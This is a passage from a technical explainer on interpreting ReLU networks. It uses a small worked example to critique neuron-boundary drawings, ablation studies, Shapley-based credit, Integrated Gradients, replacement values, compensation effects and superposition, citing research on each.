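The early sliding of the first-layer lines, described at the start, also occurred in deeper layers and seemed to happen several times during training. Darlow and Storkey interpret it as biases changing before weights. This is plausible, but the sliding alone doesn't establish it, because a change in weights can also move a line. In the worked network, b₁'s line is t = 1. Changing its bias from −1 to −0.5 moves the line to t = 0.5, but so does doubling its weights while keeping the bias at −1. A deeper line can also move because an earlier layer has changed. If a₁'s bias falls from 0 to −1, the lower arm of b₁'s line moves from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 2, even though b₁'s own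 weights and bias stay the same.

By the end of training, lines from early and late layers had settled on the corners of the bottle, and many of the bends were there too. This is partly because a ReLU network's decision boundary is straight except where it meets a neuron boundary, so a sharp corner needs at least one neuron boundary passing through it. The inner edge of class A, for example, turns at (0, 1.5) and (1.5, 0), which lie on the lines of a₁ and a₂. In *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020) found something similar in networks with one input. During training, the points where neurons switch moved towards where the target function curved most.

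### Copies, flips and a failed run

Neurons 2 and 6 in the third layer started with different lines and ended with nearly the same one. Darlow and Storkey call them copycats and describe their roles as identical, but two neurons can share a line and do different things. If we add the neuron max(0, 2 − t) to the worked network, it has the same line as b₂ but is on exactly where b₂ is off. Two neurons that switch on in the same direction can also have outgoing weights of opposite sign, so one cancels some or all of the other's effect.

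Another third-layer neuron, number 4, flipped between two very different lines late in training, when the learning rate was close to zero. The report says that this caused no change in the loss (the error that training minimises), while the accompanying blog post says only that the predictions did not seem to change much. Darlow and Storkey don't identify the cause, but the worked network shows how such a flip can be harmless. If b₁'s bias is −0.01, its line is t = 0.01, which runs across the whole picture. Raising the bias to +0.01 removes the line, because t is never negative, but changes the score by at most 0.02 at any input.

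Darlow and Storkey also compared two finished networks. In the one that reproduced the bottle better, the lines in every layer had some of the bottle's left-right symmetry. They suggest that this symmetry lets one neuron be useful on both sides of the image. This may be right, but two networks can differ in many ways, and a better fit to a symmetrical image would probably produce more symmetrical lines anyway.

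Darlow and Storkey had pictures of every neuron's line at many stages of training, but still found it "unclear" why the diamond was missing in the failed run. They guess that the early layers may not have found the symmetry, or that the starting weights may have made later layers rely on early neurons that confined them to unhelpful areas. The failed network did model the top of the bottle better than a successful one.

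### Lines that repeat and lines that never appear

Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to draw a similar network, with ten neurons per layer and a depth of five, that had learned to predict an image's brightness from pixel coordinates. They highlighted one neuron per layer in red. They compared this network with one that first passes the coordinates through sine and cosine waves, a common step called periodic encoding. SplineCam needs piecewise-linear functions, so they built each wave from five straight segments per period.

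With the encoding, some neurons' boundaries repeated across the image. Suppose a first-layer neuron has the pre-activation p(x₁) − 0.5, where p is a wave that moves between −1 and 1. The neuron switches on or off each time the wave crosses 0.5, twice per period. If the picture spans four periods, the neuron's boundary appears as eight parallel lines, although it is a single flat cut in the encoded space. Humayun and colleagues suggest that using the same neuron in many places may explain why networks with the encoding learn faster, but they didn't test this.

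Without the encoding, all ten first-layer lines crossed the image, but only four of the ten last-layer neurons had a line there. Humayun and colleagues conclude that some neurons don't actively take part in the task. That is true of a neuron that is off throughout the image, but a neuron that is on throughout also has no line and still passes its value forward. In the worked network, the window from 3 to 4 on both axes contains no lines, but at (3, 3) b₂ outputs 4 and contributes −8 to a score of −3.5.

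They also trained a network to output the distance from a point to the surface of a three-dimensional model of a rabbit. The output is positive on one side of the surface, negative on the other, and zero on the surface. On slices through the rabbit, many neurons in the deeper layers had lines close to the surface, and Humayun and colleagues infer that several neurons learn it together. But the distance between a neuron's line and a border doesn't reliably show how much the neuron affects that border. In the worked network, both edges of class A depend on neurons that switch half a unit of t away. A neuron with a line exactly on one of those edges would look more relevant, even if its outgoing weight were zero.

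### Adding height to the picture

*Why Deep Learning Works Unreasonably Well* (Welch Labs, 2025) is an educational film that draws neurons as surfaces instead of lines. Its networks learn the border around Baarle-Hertog, a Belgian municipality made up of separate pieces of land surrounded by the Netherlands. The networks take a location's coordinates as input, and their two output neurons score Belgium and the Netherlands. The predicted border is where the two scores are equal.

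Each surface lies over the map, and its height is the neuron's output. A first-layer neuron starts as a tilted plane, and the ReLU folds the part below zero flat. Each outgoing weight then stretches or shrinks the folded surface, and turns it upside down if the weight is negative. Adding the surfaces gives the pre-activations of the next layer. The fold is the neuron's boundary, and a line drawn along it leaves out the surface's height and direction.

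One of the film's networks has the same layout as the worked network, except that it has a second output. One of its second-layer neurons produces three folds that change direction where they meet the first layer's folds, and the network divides the map into ten regions. These counts match the worked network's, but the film's network got its weights from training. In a network with two layers of eight neurons, one second-layer neuron folds its surface along ten joints, while a couple of others are off over the whole map and produce no folds. When a third layer of eight is added, one of its neurons creates tiny regions around the border.

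In an even smaller network, with three hidden neurons, an unlucky starting point caused training to move the folds off the map. The ReLU outputs were then zero across the whole town. Small changes to the hidden neurons' weights no longer affected the predictions there, so training could not recover and the border stayed a straight line.

The film's largest deep network has four layers of 32 neurons and captures every part of the town, while a network with 100,000 neurons in a single layer misses some. Welch Labs adds that better training might let a much smaller single-layer network succeed, so this comparison doesn't show that 100,000 neurons are too few. At 128 hidden neurons, the surfaces become too tangled to read, and the film goes back to flat pictures.

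### Six neurons with the same line

How sharply the output bends at a neuron's boundary depends on both the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. For a network with one input and one hidden layer, Sahs and colleagues separate the position of the bend from its size. A neuron with incoming weight w, bias b and outgoing weight v switches at −b/w, and the slope of the output changes there by wv. The outgoing weight therefore affects the size of the bend but not its position.

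The worked network's score is a function of this kind if we treat t as the input. Neuron b₁ raises the slope from 0 to 1 at t = 1, and b₂ lowers it from 1 to −1 at t = 2. The following versions of b₂ all have the line t = 2:

| Version of b₂ | Outgoing weight | Slope of the score above t = 2 | Values of t in class A |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, t − 2), the original | −2 | −1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| max(0, t − 2) | −0.1 | 0.9 | above 1.5 |
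| max(0, t − 2) | 0 | 1 | above 1.5 |
| max(0, 2t − 4) | −2 | −3 | 1.5 to about 2.17 |
| max(0, 10t − 20) | −0.2 | −1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| max(0, 2 − t) | −2 | 1 | above about 1.83 |

The third version never affects the score, but a picture of neuron boundaries would still show its line. *Spline Representation and Redundancies of One-Dimensional ReLU Neural Network Models* (2022) gives conditions under which every neuron in a one-input, one-layer network produces its own bend in the output. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must be nonzero, and no two neurons may switch at the same point. A drawing of the switching points can confirm only the second condition.

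The fifth version produces the same score as the original at every input. The neuron's output is ten times as large, so at t = 3 it is 10 instead of 1, but its contribution to the score is still −2. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) groups all the weight settings related by such rescalings into a "scale orbit", since they represent the same function. Large activations or outgoing weights therefore don't necessarily make a neuron important, because we can make either as large as we like without changing the network's predictions.

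The last version is on where the original is off, but both have the same line. Even in the first layer, where a neuron's line determines the ratios between its weights and bias, it doesn't determine their overall size or sign. Rolnick and Körding could recover the sign only in a later step of their algorithm, while working on the next layer.

Typical bends also get smaller as a layer gets wider. Sahs and colleagues analysed a common method for choosing starting weights, under which the change in slope at each neuron has a standard deviation of 2/√H, where H is the number of neurons in the layer. That is 0.5 for 16 neurons and 0.05 for 1,600. A picture of the wider network would have a hundred times as many switching points, each typically marking a bend a tenth the size. Training can change this, but a drawing that marks every neuron the same way would not show whether it had.

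### A neuron without a class of its own

Some pictures colour lines by the size of the outgoing weights, which would distinguish several of the versions in the table. But when there is more than one class score, each neuron in the last hidden layer has a separate outgoing weight for each class, and the border between two classes depends on the difference between their weights. Suppose class B has its own score, fixed at zero, and we add a neuron max(0, t − 3) with an outgoing weight of 5 to both classes. Both scores now bend sharply at t = 3, but the difference between them doesn't change, so the predictions don't either.

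For neurons in earlier layers, the effect can even reverse along a single line. The boundary of a₁ is the vertical line x₁ = 0. If we cross it from left to right at x₂ = 1.7, the score starts to rise, from 0.2 on the line to 0.4 at x₁ = 0.2. At x₂ = 2.2, the score falls from 0.3 to 0.1 over the same distance. Crossing the line makes a₁ increase t in both places, but a larger t favours class A when t is between 1 and 2, and class B when t is above 2.

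As an earlier section showed, b₁ and b₂ are both off below x₂ = 1, so a first-layer neuron switching on or off there doesn't change the output. In a picture that runs from −3 to 3 on both axes, two-thirds of each first-layer line has no effect for this reason.

In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) list this kind of erasure as one of four ways, besides rescaling or reordering neurons, that weights can change without changing the network's function. To estimate how common such hidden freedom is, they took 5,000 random networks of each size, with as many inputs as neurons per layer, and counted the independent ways in which small weight changes could alter each network's output. The count reached its maximum, which is consistent with having no hidden freedom, in 66% of networks with three hidden layers of 15 neurons but only 5% of those with five such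 layers. These networks were small and untrained, so the figures may not carry over to trained ones. But they suggest that the worked network isn't a rare exception, and that deeper networks are more likely to have weights whose effects disappear in later layers.

### What the bends reveal

A bend in the line is more informative than the line's position because it shows that one neuron depends on another. In deeper layers, the connection may be indirect, as it is between the first and third layers of GINN.

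The absence of a bend is harder to interpret. Two lines may cross outside the window, or never cross at all. Consider a second-layer neuron that receives a₁ and another first-layer neuron, max(0, −x₁), with weight v:

max(0, a₁ + v·max(0, −x₁) − 1)

When v is zero or negative, this neuron is on only where x₁ is above 1, and its line is x₁ = 1. The other neuron is on only where x₁ is negative, so the two are never on together. The weight between them could therefore be 0 or −100 without changing the picture or the output. Grigsby and colleagues include pairs like this in their list.

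Bends can also make later layers look less important than they are. Sattelberg and colleagues animated the boundaries of small networks during training and observed that many deeper layers only slightly modified structures already visible in the first layers. This observation is about the shapes of the lines, not their effect on the classification. In the worked network, the second layer's lines also get all their corners from the first layer, but without b₁ and b₂ the score would be −0.5 everywhere and no input would be classified as A.

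Darlow and Storkey write in their blog post that it is "typically not useful" to consider neurons individually, although they recommend following single lines to build intuition. The line for b₂ shows that the neuron switches at t = 2 and that its input depends on a₁ and a₂. How much b₂ matters, and for which class, depends on weights that the drawing leaves out.

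## Testing a neuron's contribution by removing it or attributing the output to it

The obvious way to test how much a neuron matters is to remove it and see which predictions change. Researchers call this ablation. They usually fix the neuron's output at zero, or at its average over many inputs, and leave the other weights unchanged.

In the worked network, fixing one hidden neuron at zero has these effects:

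| Neuron removed | Class A afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | The bent band with t between 1.5 and 2.5 |
| b₂ | Everything with t above 1.5 |
| b₁ | Nothing |
| a₂ | A vertical strip with x₁ between 1.5 and 2.5 |
| a₁ | A horizontal strip with x₂ between 1.5 and 2.5 |

The lines of b₁ and b₂ have the same shape, yet class A disappears without b₁ and spreads without limit without b₂.

Removing a neuron can change other neurons' boundaries as well as delete its own. Gaines and Bi point out that erasing the boundary of a neuron in the last hidden layer leaves the picture of another ReLU network, but erasing an earlier neuron's boundary may leave a picture that no ReLU network could produce. In the worked network, removing b₂ deletes only its own line, while removing a₂ deletes the line x₂ = 0 and straightens the lines of b₁ and b₂ to x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2.

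The result also depends on the test inputs. Below the horizontal axis, a₂ is already zero, so a researcher who tested only inputs from there would conclude that the network doesn't need a₂.

### Neurons that share their work

Suppose we add an exact copy of b₂, so that both copies have an outgoing weight of −2. Above t = 2, the score is now (t − 1) − 4(t − 2) − 0.5 = 6.5 − 3t, so the outer edge of class A lies at t = 13/6, or about 2.17. Removing either copy moves the edge to 2.5, and removing both erases it. If we test the copies only one at a time, we see a small shift each time and miss that the edge depends entirely on the pair.

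Removing a neuron can also overstate its contribution. If the two copies each have an outgoing weight of −1, the network computes its original score. Removing either copy leaves a score of 0.5 everywhere above t = 2, which erases the outer edge. Each copy therefore seems responsible for the whole edge, but removing both changes no more predictions than removing one.

Removing one neuron at a time can therefore give too little or too much credit to neurons whose contributions overlap or depend on each other. The two neurons in GINN that ended training with nearly the same line may overlap in this way. Removing a group, as Keup and Helias did when they silenced ten neurons at once, captures more of the shared contribution but doesn't show how to divide the credit among the neurons.

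### Whether class-selective neurons matter more

Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class, and it is tempting to assume that the network relies on them most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit here is a neuron in a fully connected network or a whole channel in a convolutional one. μ_max is its average output for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average output for all the other classes. The measure is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

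Morcos and colleagues then fixed units at zero one at a time and recorded the change in loss on test images. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, selectivity was almost uncorrelated with this change (0.095). In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed none. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels was no more damaging than removing others. They suggest that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that methods for understanding a network through such units may be misleading.

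In the worked network, an unselective neuron can matter more than a selective one. The four inputs from the section on separability all have x₂ = −1, with x₁ = 1.8 and 2.2 for class A and x₁ = 1 and 3 for class B. On these inputs, neuron b₁ averages 1 for both classes, so its selectivity is 0. Neuron b₂ averages 0.1 for class A and 0.5 for class B, so its selectivity is 0.67. But removing b₁ causes two errors, and removing b₂ causes only one.

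Morcos and colleagues also removed growing numbers of randomly chosen units. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels deteriorated faster than those trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best withstood removal better than the five that generalised worst. Robustness to removal therefore depends partly on the whole network, so the damage from removing one unit isn't a fixed measure of that unit's role.

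### Damage that overall accuracy hides

Overall accuracy can hide a large drop in accuracy on a single class. With 365 classes of equal size, a drop of 50 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from AlexNet and ResNet18 networks and measured the change in accuracy for each class. The networks were trained on ImageNet or on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of place. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered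 accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Zhou and colleagues, like Morcos and colleagues, found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it affects overall accuracy. But they also found that removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the class it affected most. The two sets of measurements are compatible, and the disagreement is about interpretation, since a unit that matters greatly to one class in 365 is worth studying even if removing it barely changes average accuracy.

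Even when an unimportant unit is removed, the worst result among 365 classes will tend to look bad. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space and removed one of the resulting directions instead of a unit. The worst-affected class usually lost less accuracy, which is good evidence that the units specialise. The team also used properties of a unit, such as its selectivity, to predict which class its removal would harm most. On networks not used for the fitting, the predictions were right for only 38% to 39% of the units, though this is far better than guessing.

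Training affects how much a network depends on any one unit. Adding dropout to the last convolutional layer greatly reduced the damage that removing any unit there did to its worst-affected class, but increased this damage in the layer before. Batch normalisation also spread class information over more units. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* that a unit's importance depends on how independent its response is of those of other units in its layer, which can be measured without class labels.

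### Twenty units for recognising ski resorts

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed groups of units chosen for one class from a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced performance on a given class. For ski resorts, the top four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

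To test a class, they measured how well the network told it apart from all the others, counting both sides equally, so guessing would score 50%. Removing the top four units lowered the ski resort score from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger changes gave these results:

| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
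| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top 20 units were therefore both necessary for recognising ski resorts and nearly sufficient, given the rest of the network. The pattern held across the 365 classes. Removing a class's top 20 units lowered its score to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those units lowered the score by an average of 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the effects on separate ones, so the results aren't just due to choosing units that happened to matter for the test images.

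These 20 units also help the network classify scenes other than ski resorts. Removing them lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Losing one class of 365 completely could lower it by at most 0.27 points, so accuracy on other classes must have fallen too. This fits another of the paper's results, that the units matching recognisable objects most closely tended to be important to many classes.

Other studies find a similar mixture. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes some units that matter to most classes, some that matter to particular classes and some that don't matter at all. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that, in an audio model, switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected the classification of music genres more than switching off randomly chosen neurons did.

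### Averaging over many removals

To divide the credit among neurons that work together, Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, use the Shapley value, the same tool from game theory that ShapDBM applies to pixels. If V(S) is the network's performance with only the neurons in S working, and n is the number of neurons, neuron i gets

φ_i = (1/n) × sum over all sets S without i of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

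where |S| is the number of neurons in S. This is the same as putting the neurons back one by one in every possible order and averaging the improvement that neuron i makes when its turn comes. It is the only way of dividing the credit that gives nothing to a neuron that never changes the performance, gives equal credit to interchangeable neurons, and adds up correctly when the performance measure is a sum of several others.

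With removed neurons fixed at zero, the example network classifies all four inputs correctly when it has both second-layer neurons, three when it has only b₁, and two when it has only b₂ or neither. Restoring b₁ adds 1 correct input if it is restored first and 2 if it is restored second, so its value is the average, 1.5. Restoring b₂ adds 0 if it is first and 1 if it is second, so its value is 0.5. The two values add up to 2, the difference between the full network and the one with neither neuron. Removing only b₁ from the full network reduces the number of correct inputs by 2, and removing only b₂ reduces it by 1, so the separate reductions add up to 3.

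Even this credit depends on how the network is built. If we split b₂ into two copies with outgoing weights of −1 each, the score stays the same at every input, but b₁'s value falls from 1.5 to 4/3. The copies get 1/3 each, which together is more than b₂ had.

Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, removing a filter by fixing its output at its average. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so they sampled random orders of removal, stopped each one once the network no longer worked, and concentrated on filters that might belong among the top 100. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect.

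Removing ten carefully chosen filters together can do damage that removing any one of them does not, so this result need not contradict the finding that single units barely affect overall accuracy. Many of the most valuable filters were also in early layers, where Morcos and colleagues had found removal most damaging.

For particular classes, Neuron Shapley identified more damaging sets of filters to remove than did removing filters one at a time or using neuron conductance, a gradient-based method. Removing the top 20 filters for the class "carousel" reduced accuracy to 8% using Neuron Shapley's ranking and to 40% using conductance's. A filter's value can also be negative. In a network that guessed gender from faces, removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%.

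*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) also considers many removals together, but draws combinations with higher accuracy more often. A combination with 95% accuracy is about 20 times as likely to be drawn as one with 50%. A neuron counts as important if nearly all the combinations that work well keep it, or if nearly all of them leave it out.

### Splitting one prediction among the neurons

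Removal tests usually measure performance over many inputs, while attribution methods measure how much each neuron contributed to the score for a single input. In the last hidden layer of the worked network, each neuron's contribution is its output times its outgoing weight.

Earlier layers are harder because the effect of one neuron depends on the others. Integrated Gradients handles this by moving the layer's activations gradually from a baseline h′, often zero, to their actual values h. The contribution of neuron j to the output y is

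C_j = (h_j − h′_j) × the average of ∂y/∂h_j along the straight line from h′ to h

At the input (0.9, 0.9), a₁ and a₂ are both 0.9 and t is 1.8, so the score is 0.3. With both neurons at zero, it is −0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.8 to explain. Three methods divide it differently:

| Method | Contribution of a₁ | Contribution of a₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one neuron | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
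| Activation times gradient | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The gradient at the input is 1 for each neuron, but the score doesn't rise until t passes 1. Integrated Gradients accounts for this because it includes the gradients along the first part of the path, which are zero. Its contributions add up to the change in the score, a property called completeness, but a different baseline can still give different contributions.

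*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) used this method to find the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction, then generated an image that strongly activated all six. ResNet-50 gave this image the original predicted class 92% of the time, so a few neurons captured much of what the network used to make the prediction. A vision transformer gave the original class only 11% of the time under the same procedure.

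### Contributions that occur together

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, look for groups of neurons that drive predictions together. Their method, CODEC, works as follows:

1. Run the network on many images and use Integrated Gradients to calculate how much each hidden neuron contributes to the highest class score.
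2. In a convolutional network, add up the contributions across the image, which gives one number for each channel.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on these numbers. This is a small network that rebuilds each image's list of contributions from a few recurring patterns, called modes.
4. Find out which modes are active for which classes.

When CODEC was applied to ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and this concentration increased with depth. In early layers, a channel that contributed strongly in favour of the prediction at some places in the image usually contributed strongly against it at others. In later layers, a channel's positive and negative contributions were less closely related.

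The autoencoder never received class labels, but its modes matched the ImageNet classes more closely than single channels did. They also matched the classes more closely than modes found in activations did, especially in the middle layers.

To test whether the modes mattered, Melander and colleagues removed the strongest channels of the mode that best matched each of the 1,000 classes, or kept only those channels. They could stop the network from recognising a class by removing fewer channels when they used contribution modes instead of activation modes. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best modes, greatly reduced accuracy but left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the chosen channels produced a network that could recognise black widows but little else. Removal became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7.

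These tests strongly support using contributions instead of activations. They give less support to this particular way of grouping channels, because they mainly compared contribution modes with activation modes, not with individually ranked channels. Melander and colleagues also drew their test images from the same 50,000 they had used to find the modes, although this gave both kinds of modes the same advantage.

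The modes describe only positive contributions, so they can miss neurons that limit a class's region. In the worked network, b₂ never contributes positively to class A's score, so no mode for that score would include it, even though class A has no outer edge without b₂.

In a vision transformer, contribution modes again allowed more precise removal than activation modes, but the effects were weaker. In the deeper half of the network, removing the channels picked out by activation modes reduced performance on other classes more than on the target class. A channel can therefore be highly active for a class while making the model less likely to predict it. Removing all the neurons in one feedforward or attention layer lowered the model's performance by only about 10%, because the residual connections still carried the results of earlier layers forward.

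### What to put in a removed neuron's place

Removing a neuron means replacing its output with some other value, and the choice of value can change the result. The average output of b₂ over the four inputs is 0.3. Fixing its output at 0.3 moves the start of class A to t = 2.1 and causes two errors, while fixing it at zero causes one.

Either choice can also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. In the worked network, b₂ is always 0 when b₁ is 0, and 1 when b₁ is 2. Replacing b₂ with its average makes the pair (b₁, b₂) equal to (0, 0.3) at t = 1, and replacing it with zero makes the pair (2, 0) at t = 3. Neither pair can occur in the intact network, so some of the damage may come from the unusual combination rather than the loss of the neuron. The Shapley value doesn't avoid this problem, because it averages over networks with many neurons missing.

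Researchers disagree about which value should replace a removed neuron's output. Ghorbani and Zou preferred the neuron's average output because it preserves the typical size of the signal. Morcos and colleagues chose zero after finding that the average did significantly more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks, possibly because a ReLU neuron often outputs exactly zero but may rarely output its average. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) also uses zero, because averages gave more variable results. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) criticizes zero as an arbitrary value for a language model's components and repeats its main experiments with averages.

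The two replacements also test different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that setting a component's output to zero removes both its average and its variation from input to input, while replacing the output with its average removes only the variation. The paper therefore treats a large effect from zeroing as evidence only that the model needs the component in some form.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two causes of the damage seen when a component's output is replaced. Deletion is the loss of the information about the input that the component passed to later layers. Spoofing is the effect of a replacement value that passes misleading information to those layers. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with prompts such as "When Mary and John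 went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% of the damage done by replacing the output with zero and 33.0% of the damage done by replacing it with its average. Most of the apparent importance in that experiment therefore came from the replacement value. The components were attention heads and whole feedforward layers, so the figures may differ for single neurons in image classifiers.

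A neuron can also be essential without carrying any information of its own. *Shannon observables* (2025) measures the information about the class that only one neuron in a layer carries, and derives lower limits on the damage from removing that neuron. For b₂ this information is zero, because b₂ = max(0, b₁ − 1) can be calculated from b₁. The output layer can't do this calculation, however, so it still needs the fold that b₂ makes.

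Repeating an experiment with several replacement values is a sensible precaution. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-32B, using zero, the average and values from contrasting inputs. With all three, removing neurons linked to a domain hurt tasks in that domain more than removing neurons linked to other domains. This supports the ranking of the neurons, even if the exact size of each effect remains uncertain.

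### Compensation by other neurons

Removing a neuron can understate its importance because other parts of the network may compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer's effect increased. This makes it unclear whether to attribute the output to the layer that normally produces it or the one that can take over.

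Fixed weights can produce this effect, even though the name suggests that the model reacts to the damage. At the input (1.2, 1.2) in the worked network, t is 2.4, and b₁ and b₂ contribute 1.4 and −0.8 to the score. Removing a₁ lowers t to 1.2. The contribution of b₁ falls by 1.2, but b₂ switches off and stops subtracting 0.8, so the score falls by only 0.4. Neuron b₂ seems to have compensated for two-thirds of the drop in b₁'s contribution, although its formula has not changed.

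Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is how compensation generally works. They asked four language models to judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting these neurons, they moved them gradually from their normal value (λ = 1) to the value they would have for a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured how much each later component r contributed to the verdict:

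E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

If γ_r is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the main neurons in the intact model and opposes them less as their signal weakens. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of λ predicted those at two values in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

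On this account, zero and the average are two uncontrolled points on the line, and their values of λ vary with the input. This is strong evidence against emergency repair in these components, but weaker evidence about compensation in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights were visibly linked to words for true and false. The straight line also holds only between λ = −1 and λ = 1.

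Retraining allows real compensation, because the remaining weights can change. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removed groups of neurons from image classifiers and then retrained them. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 recovered from most removals, and sometimes performed better than before. However, removing the neurons with the largest 10% of weights reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level, and it had not recovered after 20 epochs of retraining. Most of the lasting damage came from removing neurons in a narrow band around the top 0.1%. Large weights don't necessarily make a neuron important, as the rescaled versions of b₂ showed, but in these trained networks they helped predict which removals would do lasting damage.

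## Whether neurons, directions or regions are the right unit of explanation

Ablation and attribution estimate how much a neuron matters, but not what it represents. An explanation of a network needs both, and single neurons may be the wrong parts to describe. In the network from the worked example, the second layer uses only the sum a₁ + a₂. Researchers call such a weighted combination of neurons a direction in activation space.

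### Neurons and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014), Szegedy and colleagues tested whether individual neurons are more meaningful than other directions in a layer. They compared the images that activated a single neuron most strongly with the images that scored highest along a random direction in the same layer. In both sets, the images tended to share recognisable features, and the researchers saw no sign that the neurons were more meaningful than the random directions.

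This comparison depends on people looking at a few top images and naming what they share. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) cites a warning from research on the language model BERT that a neuron's top examples can suggest one simple concept when the neuron encodes something far more complex. If people find themes too easily, neurons and random directions will look equally meaningful even if they aren't. Zhou and colleagues measured effects on predictions instead, and their rotation test favoured neurons.

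There is also a mathematical reason to expect neurons to be special. In a network without activation functions, we can rotate a layer's activations and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, so no set of axes is better than another. A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, it turns the pre-activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The "privileged basis" hypothesis holds that this broken symmetry makes a network more likely to align independent features (properties of the input that it represents) with single neurons.

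### Three features in two neurons

Many neurons don't fit that hypothesis. Black and colleagues show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists, words such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. These are polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

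One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The following example adapts one of theirs. Neuron n₁ responds to cat ears and car wheels, and n₂ responds to dog noses and car wheels. Three neurons in the next layer try to tell the features apart:

| Image contains | n₁, n₂ | Ear: max(0, n₁ − n₂) | Nose: max(0, n₂ − n₁) | Wheel: max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1.5) |
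|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat ear | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog nose | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car wheel | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cat ear and dog nose | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cat ear at double strength | 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first three rows are correct even though n₁ and n₂ are both polysemantic. A cat ear partly activates the wheel neuron, but the threshold of 1.5 suppresses this interference. The fourth row is wrong because an ear and a nose together produce the same activations as a wheel. But if each feature occurs independently in 1% of images, two or more occur together in only about 3 images in 10,000, so packing rare features together causes few errors.

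Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Suppose a two-neuron layer represents two features, one as (2, 1) and the other as (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both features, but the layer has a dimension for each feature. The direction 2n₁ − n₂ gives 3 for the first feature and 0 for the second, so different axes can separate them.

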